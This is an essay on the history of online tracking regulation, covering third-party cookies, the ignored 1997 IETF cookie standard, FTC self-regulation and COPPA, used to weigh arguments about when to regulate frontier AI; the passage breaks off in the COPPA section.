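# What the Late Regulation of Online Advertising Suggests About When to Regulate Frontier AI

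## How tracking-based advertising works and why the timing of rules is disputed

In online advertising, companies buy space on websites and in apps to reach the people who use them. Some of it is contextual, meaning the ad is matched to the page, so an article about tennis carries an ad for rackets whoever is reading. Much of the rest is behavioral, meaning a company chooses the ad for a particular person from a record of what that person has done online. To build such a record, a company has to recognize the same person on many sites. For most of the web's history, the usual tool for this was the cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and the browser sends back with later requests.

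According to Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026), in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, the first banner ad probably ran in 1994, for AT&T. By 2023 digital advertising in the United States was worth an estimated $257.7 billion, and it now brings in about 67% of the country's advertising revenue.

Binding rules on tracking arrived late and in pieces. The European Union adopted the ePrivacy Directive, a law on storing data on people's devices, in 2002, amended it in 2009, and has applied a broader privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since May 2018. The United States relied for years on rules that the industry wrote for itself. The most visible result of these efforts is the consent banner, a website notice that asks visitors to accept or refuse tracking, which few people like. People now cite this history in arguments over frontier AI, meaning the most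 capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Some see it as a warning against waiting to regulate, while others see it as a warning against rules that outlive their usefulness.

### How a cookie lets a company follow a browser

Browsers and web servers exchange messages under the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, or HTTP. A browser asks for a page and the server sends it. HTTP is stateless, which means that nothing in the protocol connects one request to earlier requests from the same browser. Statelessness made early browsers and servers easier to build, but it made an online shop much harder, because a server that treats every click as a first visit cannot keep track of a shopping basket. The server also could not rely on the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, because a whole office may share one and a home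 connection may get a new one every time.

Netscape, whose browser soon dominated the early web, shipped a fix in September 1994. Along with the page, the server sends a short string called a cookie, say "visitor 4471". The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to each later request to that server, which looks up 4471 in its database and finds the visitor's shopping basket. The browser returns the cookie only to the server that set it, or to a group of related servers, so a bookshop cannot read a newspaper's cookies.

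That restriction looks as if it should rule out tracking across sites. It doesn't, because of how browsers assemble a page. The text may come from one server and the pictures from several others, and the browser fetches each piece with a separate request. Suppose a newspaper and a shoe shop both use the same advertising network, a firm that places ads on many sites:

1. A reader opens an article about marathon training. The newspaper's page contains an instruction to fetch a picture from the network's server.
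2. The browser requests the picture, and the request usually reveals which page the picture is for. The network's server finds no cookie attached, so it sends the picture together with a new one, "browser 82", and starts a record: browser 82, marathon training.
3. An hour later the same person looks at running shoes in the shop. The shop's page also contains a picture from the network.
4. The browser requests that picture, and since the request goes to the network's server, it attaches "browser 82". The network adds the shoes to the record.
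5. When the person returns to the newspaper, the network can fill the space with an ad for those shoes.

The browser returned each cookie only to the company that set it, so the newspaper and the shop never read each other's cookies. The network could link the two visits because it had a picture on both pages. Its cookie is a third-party cookie, meaning one that comes from a company other than the site the person is visiting, while the shop's own basket cookie is a first-party cookie. The network didn't need the reader's name, but if the reader gives an email address to a company that shares data with the network, the network can add the address to its record.

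Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) reported in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* that, in practice, a visit to one website often brings in cookies from dozens of ad networks. Deleting cookies does not always help, because firms can also recognize a device by other means, such as its particular combination of settings. The same chapter describes both benefits and harms of this kind of advertising. It funds newspapers, email accounts and translation tools that people use for free. But people who suspect they are being watched may hesitate to look up an illness or read about politics. People also lose track of who holds what information about them, and firms can sort them by whether they seem worth pursuing as customers.

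Most online ad sales now take place through automated auctions, one ad at a time, in a process called real-time bidding. While a page loads, the site or a company acting for it sends an ad exchange a description of the available ad space. The description typically includes the page's address, the type of device, a rough location and an identifier for the browser. The exchange forwards it to many potential bidders, who look up the identifier in their own records and make an offer. The highest bidder's ad appears a fraction of a second later. By then the visitor's data has reached the exchange, any company acting for the site and every company invited to bid, including those that lost.

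Any rule about tracking has to set a default for visitors who do nothing. An opt-in rule forbids tracking until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person objects. Because many people never change a setting, the two rules can produce very different results even when people's preferences are the same. Marketers tend to argue that anyone who fails to opt out has implicitly consented. But opt-in rules can fail too. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued well before the GDPR took effect that people click OK on almost any request that pops up, especially when the site won't let them in otherwise. The chapter concludes that policymakers should consider banning tracking practices that society would be better off without.

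### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of why decisions such as whether to ban the worst tracking practices in 1996 are hard. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people need to know about them and be able to change the technology, but these conditions tend not to hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

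*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars with little trouble, but no one could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Decades later the problems were obvious, but by then changing the car meant changing everything that had grown up around it.

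Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the dilemma, and concluded that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and fix it, both at little expense. Yet people often cite the dilemma as though it settled the matter in favor of acting early. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars who invoke it seldom engage with Collingridge's case for correctable decisions. They draw much practical advice from Collingridge's books, such as keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and continuing to scrutinize a technology after it has become entrenched.

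Croy objects that making a system easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a program for monitoring air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments. So following the advice to stay flexible requires some of the forecasting that Collingridge had given up on. Croy answers that most technologies are neither completely unknown nor completely rigid, and that people can predict them to a degree.

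The historical record is also less discouraging than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. Regulators could understand a new engine's exhaust without understanding everything about the engine. They acted only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but then largely caught up. The article predicts that regulators will have more trouble when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to a technology, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

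Tracking only partly fits Collingridge's account. Its harms depend a lot on what companies do with the data, which makes it one of the harder cases. But people knew more about the risks in the early years than his account implies. The engineers behind the 1997 cookie standard had already identified third-party cookies as a threat to privacy, but they had no way to make anyone comply.

### Path dependence, and what it takes to show a lock-in

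Technologies become hard to change through what economists call path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the route that led to it as well as on present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway track width. More than half the world's railways use a gauge of four feet eight and a half inches, although engineers have usually favored a broader one. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it.

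Several mechanisms keep such a choice in place. One is sunk investment, where a company keeps using old equipment because it has already paid for it, though only until the equipment wears out. Compatibility lasts longer, because railway track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains, as well as neighboring lines. Habit has a similar effect when typists have learned one keyboard and offices buy machines to suit them. Organized beneficiaries, the firms and trade groups that depend on an arrangement, will also fight to keep it.

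A small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert reproduces, shows how sensible choices can lead to a poor result. People choose between two techniques, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. After *n* people have adopted a technique, its value to the next adopter is 10 + *n*/10 for technique A and 4 + 3*n*/10 for technique B. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and picks A, and so does everyone after that, because B stays at 4 while nobody uses it. If everyone had chosen B instead, it would have been worth as much as A after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A. The earliest adopters are better off with A, but once enough people have joined, the total value is lower than if everyone had chosen B.

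Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, think that such stories prove much less than they seem to. If B is really so much better, its owner can sell it at a loss to the first thirty customers and make the money back later. More generally, persistence does not show that anyone is stuck with a bad outcome. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three situations. An early choice may persist and do no harm, as when one of two equally good video formats happens to win. It may turn out to be inferior in a way nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not an error in any useful sense. Or people may have failed to take a better alternative that was known, feasible and worth its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last as a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often.

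This is a demanding test for tracking. The decades-long survival of third-party cookies does not by itself prove lock-in. One would also have to show that a workable alternative existed, that people knew about it, and that the gain from switching exceeded the cost. Puffert defends path dependence with two points that also apply here. The first is that poor foresight is normal with a new technology, so a test that excuses every unforeseeable mistake leaves out most of the interesting cases. The second is that the three-way scheme does not cover who wins and who loses, which is hard to ignore in behavioral advertising. Moradi and colleagues find clear evidence of growth for the intermediaries that handle data, but much thinner evidence of comparable gains for merchants, publishers and consumers. They report that when the *Guardian* audited its own automated ad sales, it found that it received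 30 pence of each pound that advertisers spent.

Both business practices and rules can become hard to change, and the arguments about timing depend on distinguishing the two. Practice lock-in means that a business practice becomes harder to change as companies, products and users come to depend on it. For example, a newspaper plans its budget around targeted ads, and an ad exchange builds its whole product on the identifier. Rule lock-in means that a rule persists after the reasons for it have weakened, because institutions and businesses have adapted to it. For example, a law that requires a notice creates work for people who design, advise on and audit notices, and some of them will want to keep the law.

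There are reasons to think that rules are harder to change than market standards. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcing processes. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his reasons: politics depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, those in power can use their authority to gain more, and it is complicated and opaque. Even Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, concede that persistence may seem self-evident in law, where courts follow precedent, and that less is known about path dependence outside markets. They argued that a rival with a better product and a financial stake could displace a bad standard, but a bad statute has no such rival.

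### Four claims about timing

Most arguments about when to regulate a new technology rest on one or more of four claims.

- **Untouched practices become too costly to change.** This is practice lock-in as a forecast. If it holds for advertising, late rules should have failed or done great damage, and a late rule that removed an established practice cheaply would count against it.
- **Early rules fix bad norms.** Lawmakers who act before they understand a technology aim at the wrong thing, and rule lock-in preserves the error. The telling evidence would be an early rule that stayed in force long after its own regulators had stopped defending it.
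- **Waiting yields better rules.** Here it is not enough that later rules were better. Lawmakers must also have used what the delay taught them, since years that pass without anyone learning anything are only years of delay.
- **Timing matters less than whether a rule binds, whom it binds and whether it can be revised.** On this view a toothless rule fails in any year. The claim sits closest to Collingridge's own advice, and rules from the same period that met very different fates would support it.

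The first two are compatible, so a government may have to choose which kind of lock-in to risk. The advertising record cannot settle any of the four outright, because we cannot observe how the web would have developed under an effective ban in 1997. But it does offer a range of rules, early and late, strict and weak, that different bodies aimed at roughly the same practice.

People now ask these questions about frontier AI because developers are deploying it faster than governments write policy, and because many risks become apparent only once systems are in wide use. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) ties this pattern directly to Collingridge. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine can make the course of AI difficult or impossible to reverse, and that the timing of a rule therefore matters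 as much as its content.

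## The 1997 cookie standard that browsers ignored

The engineers who foresaw the problems with third-party cookies worked through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can take part, and members debate proposals on public mailing lists until they reach "rough consensus". A panel of experienced members, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), reviews the result, and the IETF then publishes it as a numbered document called an RFC, short for "request for comments". The IETF has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but companies mostly follow RFCs because their products have to work with everyone else's.

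In December 1995 Larry Masinter, who chaired the IETF's working group on HTTP, asked a few people to agree on one way for websites to remember visitors. They had three proposals to choose from. Brian Behlendorf wanted the browser to pick its own identifier, which would last only until the user closed it. David Kristol of Bell Labs had designed a simple scheme in which a browser returned data only to the exact server that had sent it. Lou Montulli of Netscape proposed the cookie, which Netscape's browser already supported.

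Kristol led the group, which grew from three people to eight. His own design had some support on the mailing list, but the group soon dropped it because any new mechanism would have to work alongside the cookies that websites were already using. Cookies were then only fifteen months old, but the group could no longer start from a different design, though it could still write rules for cookies.

### What the rule required

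Privacy came up within weeks. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, saw that companies could use third-party cookies to build profiles of people, and he persuaded the others that Europeans, at least, would object. In October 1995 the European Union had adopted a directive that called for people's informed consent before anyone collected their data, and Kristol thought that third-party cookies would probably violate it. The group barely knew that advertising networks existed, so it was not aiming at them. DoubleClick, which soon became one of the leading networks, incorporated in January 1996, and nobody mentioned it in the group's discussions until June.

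By February 1996 the group had identified third-party cookies as a serious threat to privacy and had drafted a restriction. The final standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), barred browsers from using "unverifiable" requests to start or continue a cookie session with an unrelated site. A request is unverifiable if the user has no option of reviewing its address before the browser sends it. Users can usually review the address of a link before clicking it, but not the address of an image that the browser fetches automatically. Browser makers could include a setting that lifted the ban, but only "so long as these override options default to 'off'".

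Under this rule, the advertising network in the earlier example of the newspaper and the shoe shop could still have delivered its pictures. But the browser would have refused to store the network's cookie, "browser 82", so the network could not have used it to link the marathon article to the running shoes. The shop's own basket would still have worked.

Kristol and Montulli also required browsers to let people switch cookies off completely and find out whether a site was keeping a session open. If a browser asked whether to keep cookies when it closed, the default answer was supposed to be no.

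### Fourteen months

The working group had essentially finished its text after seven months. Publication took another seven, partly because the IESG wanted stricter privacy language than the group thought practical.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1994 | Netscape releases a browser that supports cookies |
| December 1995 | Kristol's group starts work |
| January 1996 | DoubleClick incorporates |
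| February 1996 | The group identifies third-party cookies as a privacy threat |
| July 1996 | Masinter sends the nearly final text to the IESG |
| December 1996 | The IESG approves it |
| February 1997 | The IETF publishes it as RFC 2109 |
| October 2000 | The IETF publishes a revised version, RFC 2965 |

At the start of those fourteen months, Netscape's Navigator dominated the market and Microsoft's Internet Explorer barely existed. By early 1997 Internet Explorer had a 20 to 30% share and was still growing. Online shops had invested in software that relied on Netscape's version of the cookie. Advertising networks had become common, and many had built their business on recognizing browsers across sites.

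The rise of Internet Explorer also exposed a technical flaw. The standard added new fields to the cookie, on the assumption that older browsers would take the first field as the cookie's name and value. Navigator did, but Internet Explorer took the last field it didn't recognize. In one test, Holtman's server sent Internet Explorer a cookie and got back only the cookie's maximum age. Holtman reported the problem in October 1996, but RFC 2109 came out with the flaw still in it, and the working group had to start on a revision at once.

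The advertising networks learned of the rule late and protested. They felt blindsided because they hadn't known that the IETF was writing a cookie standard. Kristol later conceded that the group had perhaps been remiss in not telling them, although the process was open and the group had at first known little about what the networks did.

In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that turning third-party cookies off by default was practically the same as banning them, because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Yaron Goland of Microsoft warned that small websites that depended on advertising might close. Supporters of the rule replied that the networks could still sell and deliver ads, and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking people. Masinter called a halt to the discussion after 69 messages in seven days.

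Merriman was probably right about the default. In 2001 the analytics company WebSideStory reported that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. Kristol thought this could mean that people didn't mind cookies, but also that they had never heard of them or had given up on browsers' clumsy controls.

The rule's supporters had their own weakness, a lack of evidence. When people asked Kristol at the time whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say that they were hypothetical as far as he knew, though he didn't expect anyone committing them to admit it. He felt vindicated a few years later by DoubleClick's plan to combine its browsing records with the files of Abacus, a company that held data on named consumers. In Collingridge's terms, the group had half of the knowledge it needed, because it understood exactly how the harm would work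 but could not yet point to anyone who had suffered it.

### Why Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on

Kristol's explanation is that the browser makers listened to the people who paid them. Netscape and Microsoft sold server software to businesses and gave browsers away to win market share, so most browser users paid them nothing. The businesses wanted advertising, and the networks that supplied it wanted to target their ads, which was easiest with third-party cookies.

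In an interview for *Lou Montulli the man who invented the browser cookie* (Kihn, 2019), Montulli confirmed that Netscape had planned to give its browser away and make its money on servers. But he said that many businesses paid for the browser anyway, and that Netscape came to depend on this income until Microsoft forced it to make the browser free. So Kristol's explanation may fit Microsoft better than Netscape, which had some paying browser users in those years.

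Montulli co-wrote a standard that told browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, yet according to Kihn he also decided by himself in 1996 that Netscape's browser would accept them. Judson (2020), in *To understand where the cookie is headed, let's look at its history*, writes instead that the browser makers embraced third-party cookies "despite Montulli's protests". Kihn spoke to Montulli and refers to Montulli's own written account of the decision, while Judson, an executive at an advertising technology company, draws on a newspaper interview from 2001. Kihn's version seems more likely, and if it is right, one engineer set the default for most of the web's users.

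Montulli told Kihn that if someone outlawed the use of cookies for ad tracking, advertisers would move to other techniques. One is fingerprinting, or recognizing a device by its settings, which leaves the user with nothing to delete. Benjamin Franz had similarly warned on the IETF's mailing list in 1996 that tight limits on sharing cookies would push websites toward hidden methods and give users a false sense of security. This is a good argument against a rule that covers only cookies, but a weaker one for leaving third-party cookies on, since a company can fingerprint a device whether or not the browser accepts its cookies.

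Netscape responded to the debate by adding a setting that let users refuse third-party cookies, but it left the cookies on by default. It could have followed the privacy rule just by changing that default, which suggests that the flaw in the new cookie format was not what stopped the browser makers from following the rule.

While the standard was being revised, Dan Jaye proposed "certified cookies", which would carry a signed statement of how the sender would use the data. Outside auditors would check that the statement was true, and the browser would accept or refuse each cookie according to the user's preferences. The advertising networks came to favor this approach over a simple on-off switch. By August 1997 people were repeating the same arguments about the revision, so Kristol took the privacy rules out until the working group had agreed on the technical parts. When he put them back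 in February 1998, nobody objected. By then people had told the mailing list that neither Microsoft nor Netscape would adopt the revised standard, so opponents may have seen little reason to keep fighting it.

The IESG then held the document for about two years because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy. RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, five and a half years after the first discussions, with the third-party default intact. The major vendors largely ignored it. Kristol doubted they would ever adopt it, since websites had little reason to rewrite working software and people were replacing their browsers less often.

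### Would seven months have made a difference?

Kristol's first conclusion was that timing matters. He particularly regretted the delay, because the rule had few organized opponents at first but later threatened an industry.

If the IETF had published the standard in July 1996, Netscape alone could have put the rule into effect for most users, because it still had most of the market. Online shops had less money tied up in the old cookies then, and the advertising networks were only getting started. If Netscape had switched off third-party cookies at that point, the networks would have had to build their business on something else from the beginning, at little cost to anyone. This fits the claim that practices left alone become too costly to change, and suggests that the cost can start rising within months.

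But Netscape could find out what the rule would be before it was published, because Montulli was in the group that wrote it. The group repeatedly asked about Netscape's plans, and Kristol later concluded that the text had moved in a direction the company could not support. An earlier RFC would also have had the same technical flaw, since Kristol found the problem in an older version of Internet Explorer. So publishing the RFC seven months earlier would probably have changed little by itself. Acting early would have made it easy for Netscape to comply, but compliance would still have been voluntary.

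A government might have been able to force the choice. Two companies made the leading browsers, which gave regulators a control point, a place where a few actors can make a rule effective for everyone. The European Union had a directive that seemed to apply, and in February 1999 its working party on data protection criticized the way common browsers handled cookies, but only in a nonbinding recommendation. Kristol came to think that engineers could not settle such conflicts and that the political process had to.

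He also advised future standards writers to involve everyone with a stake in the outcome. That might have produced a standard that browser makers were willing to follow, but the group could easily have lost its strict default, because the advertising networks would have opposed it from the first draft. The major browsers never adopted that default, so RFC 2109 provides little evidence about whether early rules fix bad norms.

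### From a required default to a recommendation

In April 2011 the IETF replaced the old standard with RFC 6265, which let browser makers choose their own policy on third-party cookies. By then, browsers had ignored the strict 1997 default for fourteen years.

Another standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), later sided firmly with Kristol's group. Its Technical Architecture Group advises on the web's overall design. In *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed*, a finding the group adopted by consensus, Guy, Appelquist and Beeman (2024) call on all browsers to drop support for third-party cookies. They argue that tracking networks collect data in ways people cannot see or understand, and that this gives power to intermediaries at the expense of the sites people visit.

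Holtman had worried about similar profiling in 1996, but third-party cookies had since become more complicated to remove. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that some features people expect from the web now depend on them. They want purpose-built replacements that don't bring the tracking back, and they urge a strict timeline. Some browser makers had already restricted third-party cookies by then, but the W3C, like the IETF before it, cannot compel the others to do so.

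The IETF is still revising its cookie standard. IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) announced the approval of a replacement for RFC 6265 in December 2025, and reported broad participation from implementers and no particular controversy. The working group's document list, IETF's *HTTP (httpbis)*, showed the replacement still waiting for final approval after 361 days in the publication queue.

Editors at Apple and Google wrote the planned successor to that document. In *Cookies*, van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026) credit RFC 2109 with an explicit warning about tracking across sites. Their draft recommends a policy "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit," but does not require browsers to block third-party cookies or take any other specific approach. It describes the browsers' current restrictions as experiments, since it is too early to declare a consensus on the best mechanism. The draft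 expired on November 22, 2026, as IETF drafts do after six months unless someone renews them. The HTTPBIS Working Group's *Session Summary* (2026) records an update on the draft in July, so the editors may well submit another version.

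## Two American choices: a children's privacy law and self-regulation for everyone else

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was the obvious US body to take up the conflict that Kristol's group had failed to settle. It had been studying online privacy since 1995. It could not write a general privacy law, but it could ask Congress for one.

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites. Only 14% of a sample of 674 commercial sites gave visitors any notice of how they handled personal information. The agency asked Congress to protect children's privacy online, and four months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). For adults, the FTC put off any recommendation and urged companies to write and enforce their own rules.

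From 2000, a children's website needed a parent's permission to collect a ten-year-old's name and address, while a site collecting the same details from a 40-year-old mostly had to keep whatever promises it had made. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of online advertising offers, because the country, the agency and the years were the same.

### DoubleClick and Abacus

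Self-regulation for adults faced its first big test almost at once. In November 1999 DoubleClick completed its merger with Abacus Direct, a company that kept records of what people ordered from catalogs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, estimated that DoubleClick tracked people on more than 11,000 websites and had built roughly 100 million profiles, mostly under cookie numbers with no names attached. Abacus had its customers' names, and its database covered more than 2.4 billion purchases through 1,100 catalogs, according to Internet News' *Privacy Groups Troubled By DoubleClick-Abacus Deal*.

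If someone typed a name and address into even one site that shared its data with DoubleClick, the company could match that person's cookie to the Abacus file. The record for "browser 82" in the earlier example would then also hold a name, a street address and years of catalog orders.

DoubleClick had said in earlier privacy policies that its information would stay anonymous. In February 2000 EPIC complained to the FTC that the plan broke this promise and was therefore deceptive. The attorneys general of New York and Michigan opened inquiries, and DoubleClick soon faced six lawsuits. *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (Parker, 2000) reported that DoubleClick's business partners were getting nervous too. The search engine AltaVista decided to require opt-in consent before anyone tracked its users, and the delivery company Kozmo was reportedly trying to get out of its contract.

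On March 2, DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, called the plan a mistake. He promised that the company would not link names to browsing records "until there is agreement between government and industry on privacy standards".

This was a success for publicity and existing law. A few weeks of pressure stopped the most alarming project in online advertising without action by Congress. But O'Connor had promised only a pause, and the pressure did not last. The FTC closed its investigation in January 2001, though Internet News' *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* reported that the closing letter was not necessarily a finding of innocence. DoubleClick then resumed working out how to combine the two sets of data. A spokesman quoted in Chief Marketer's *An Urge to Merge* expected a procedure by the second or third quarter of the year.

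### The FTC asks for a law, twice

While its DoubleClick inquiry was open, the FTC finished another survey of websites, which it published that May as *Privacy Online* (2000). It checked a random sample of busy American commercial sites and, separately, most of the 100 busiest. It measured them against four long-standing principles: sites should tell people what they collect (notice), let them decide about further uses of their data (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and keep it safe (security).

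| | Random sample (335 sites) | Busiest sites (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected an email address or other personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met all four principles, at least in part* | 20% | 42% |
| Met notice and choice* | 41% | 60% |
| Displayed the seal of a privacy program | 8% | 45% |
| Let third parties set cookies | 57% | 78% |
| Told visitors about those cookies** | 22% | 51% |

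*Of sites that collected personal information. **Of sites that let third parties set cookies.

These scores were generous. A site that let people update their email address got credit for access, whatever else it had on file. The FTC also took each site's statements at face value, since it had no way to check what the site did.

The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress to make the four principles binding on consumer websites and to let an agency fill in the details. Commissioner Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and complained that the majority had not weighed what a law would cost (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*).

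The advertising networks got a report of their own in July. Eight of them, including DoubleClick, had formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) the previous November and had negotiated a set of principles with government staff. Their rules depended on whether the data carried a name and on when the network had collected it:

- To link browsing records that it already held to a person's name, a network needed opt-in consent.
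- To link future browsing to a name, it needed only a prominent notice at the point of collection and a way to opt out.
- To profile a browser without a name, it needed a notice in the website's privacy policy and a way to opt out.

DoubleClick could therefore have merged Abacus's names with new browsing records for anyone who did not object. O'Connor had promised to wait for an agreement between government and industry. Less than five months later, he had what looked much like one, and DoubleClick had helped write it.

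The commissioners liked the principles but thought them insufficient, and in the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) they asked for "backstop legislation" by a vote of four to one. The NAI's members accounted for over 90% of the network advertising business, but the group had no authority over the rest, newcomers, or members who quit. A network also could not force a website to post a notice if the two had no contract.

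Two statements attached to *Online Profiling* argued against a broad law. Swindle saw no market failure and thought it wrong to burden a whole industry because of an unidentified 10% of it. Thomas Leary, who supported part of the recommendation, argued that people who refuse profiling but still get everything it pays for are free riding on those who accept it. He did not object to letting people leave a site before it recorded their visit, but he thought it should be legal to reward visitors who agreed to profiling.

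The market was still small. According to the FTC, spending on internet advertising had grown from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999. The 1999 figure is less than a fiftieth of what American digital advertising was worth in 2023, so a binding rule in 2000 would have disrupted far less business than the same rule would today.

### Muris decides to wait

Congress did not pass the law. Timothy Muris became chairman of the FTC in June 2001, and that October he announced that he would not ask Congress for one. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, granted that a law might give consumers confidence and spare companies a patchwork of state rules, but he thought it was too soon to write a good one.

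His best evidence was the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which had required banks to send their customers privacy notices and had produced, in his words, "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He also pointed out that an FTC advisory committee had been unable to agree on what access and security should mean in practice. Companies collected more information offline than online, so he saw little sense in a law for websites alone. With the internet's growth slowing, he wanted better figures on costs and benefits before Congress legislated. Meanwhile, the FTC could enforce existing laws, and he planned to raise its spending on privacy by 50%.

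Muris was right to worry about notices. The law the FTC had requested in 2000 relied heavily on them and could easily have produced millions more that nobody read. His point about slowing growth is less convincing, because a young industry in a slump has less to lose from a change of rules than it will after another decade of expansion.

Muris did support some regulation. In the same speech, he proposed a national list of people who did not want calls from telemarketers. The Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003 and gave people a single opt-out that the government ran and could enforce with fines. Adults got no comparable opt-out from online tracking in those years.

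Muris does not deserve all the blame for the delay. His predecessor, Robert Pitofsky, had wanted a privacy law, but Congress had not passed one, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*. Muris ended the agency's pressure for a law.

### What self-regulation delivered

The NAI had 12 member companies in November 2000. According to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), that number fell to five a year later and to two in 2002 and 2003. The dot-com crash explains part of the fall, since several of the early networks closed or merged. But the NAI also created a class of associate members who did not have to follow its principles, and by 2005 they outnumbered the full members. Dixon wrote for the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, but people in the industry had noticed the low participation too. At an industry conference in 2007, the consultant Alan Chapell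 counted at least 50 companies that sold behavioral targeting and about ten that had fully signed up.

Enforcement also weakened. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. At first TRUSTe published the number and subject of the complaints it received. Dixon found that it later published only the number it had resolved, and that from September 2006 it published nothing specific to the NAI. For one year during this period, TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, the group it was overseeing.

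The main protection for consumers was the opt-out cookie. Someone who did not want behavioral ads could visit the NAI's website, which would place a cookie in their browser that signaled member networks not to target it. But anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out, and the targeting would start again. The cookie also did not stop networks from recognizing a computer by other means, such as the separate storage used by Adobe's Flash video player, which most people did not know they had.

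In February 2009, after another round of workshops and comments, FTC staff published *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising*. Under these principles, which were still voluntary, companies were to be open about tracking and give people control over it, protect the data and keep it for a limited time, get consent before materially changing how they used data they already held, and get express consent before using sensitive data.

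The FTC staff's revised principles covered data without a name attached, over industry objections, and extended to mobile phones, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Staff Revises Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising*. But they left out tracking that a company did only on its own sites. The staff promised to watch the industry for another year. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance", in a statement quoted in CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*.

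The big advertising trade groups responded by creating the Digital Advertising Alliance and introducing a small icon that was supposed to appear with behavioral ads. In early 2011, Komanduri, Shay and colleagues checked how well the 66 companies then in the NAI were complying (*AdChoices*, 2011). They visited 400 pages on the 100 most popular American sites and found 164 that had a member network present and ads that did not seem to match the page. Only 35% of those pages carried the required notice. The researchers could not be sure which ads were behavioral, but industry estimates put the share at around 80%, far above the 35% of pages with a notice.

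They also tried the opt-out tools. In each of three browsers, the alliance's tool failed to set one company's opt-out cookie, though not always the same company's. Neither tool worked in Apple's Safari with its default settings, because Safari blocked third-party cookies, including the ones that recorded an opt-out. Six companies had joined in the previous three months, so anyone who had opted out of every member before then had not opted out of those six.

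The audit did find that every member offered some way to opt out and that 83% met the privacy-notice requirements. The second figure excludes a rule that members declare their support for the new alliance, which only one had done. Compliance with the icon requirement was also rising in the last weeks of the study.

Even a flawless opt-out tool would have done less than most people assumed. Mayer (2011) pointed out in *Tracking the Trackers* that members had to let people opt out of seeing ads based on tracking, but did not have to stop the tracking. Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out* describes a Stanford test in which more than half of 64 members' sites left tracking cookies on the computer after the visitor had opted out.

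NAI membership collapsed in the years after the request for a law failed, then rose from 34 companies in January 2010 to 66 in February 2011, when the FTC was again asking whether self-regulation worked. Fear of a law may not fully explain the rise, since the advertising business was also growing fast in 2010. But the pattern fits Dixon's view that the NAI weakened once outside pressure eased.

After Google bought DoubleClick in 2007, adults had to look to other protections, first the Do Not Track browser signal and later California's opt-out law. *In Support of Standards for Digital Advertising* (Wilson, 2023) concluded that the FTC's reliance on notice and consent had never made data collection meaningfully transparent. This history is poor support for the claim that waiting yields better rules. The FTC did learn from the years after 2001, but it put what it learned into recommendations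 that companies could ignore.

### What the children's law required

COPPA applies to websites and online services directed to children under 13, and to general websites that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child that young. The operator must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can ask to see the information and have it deleted, and a site cannot require a child to disclose more information than a game or activity reasonably needs.

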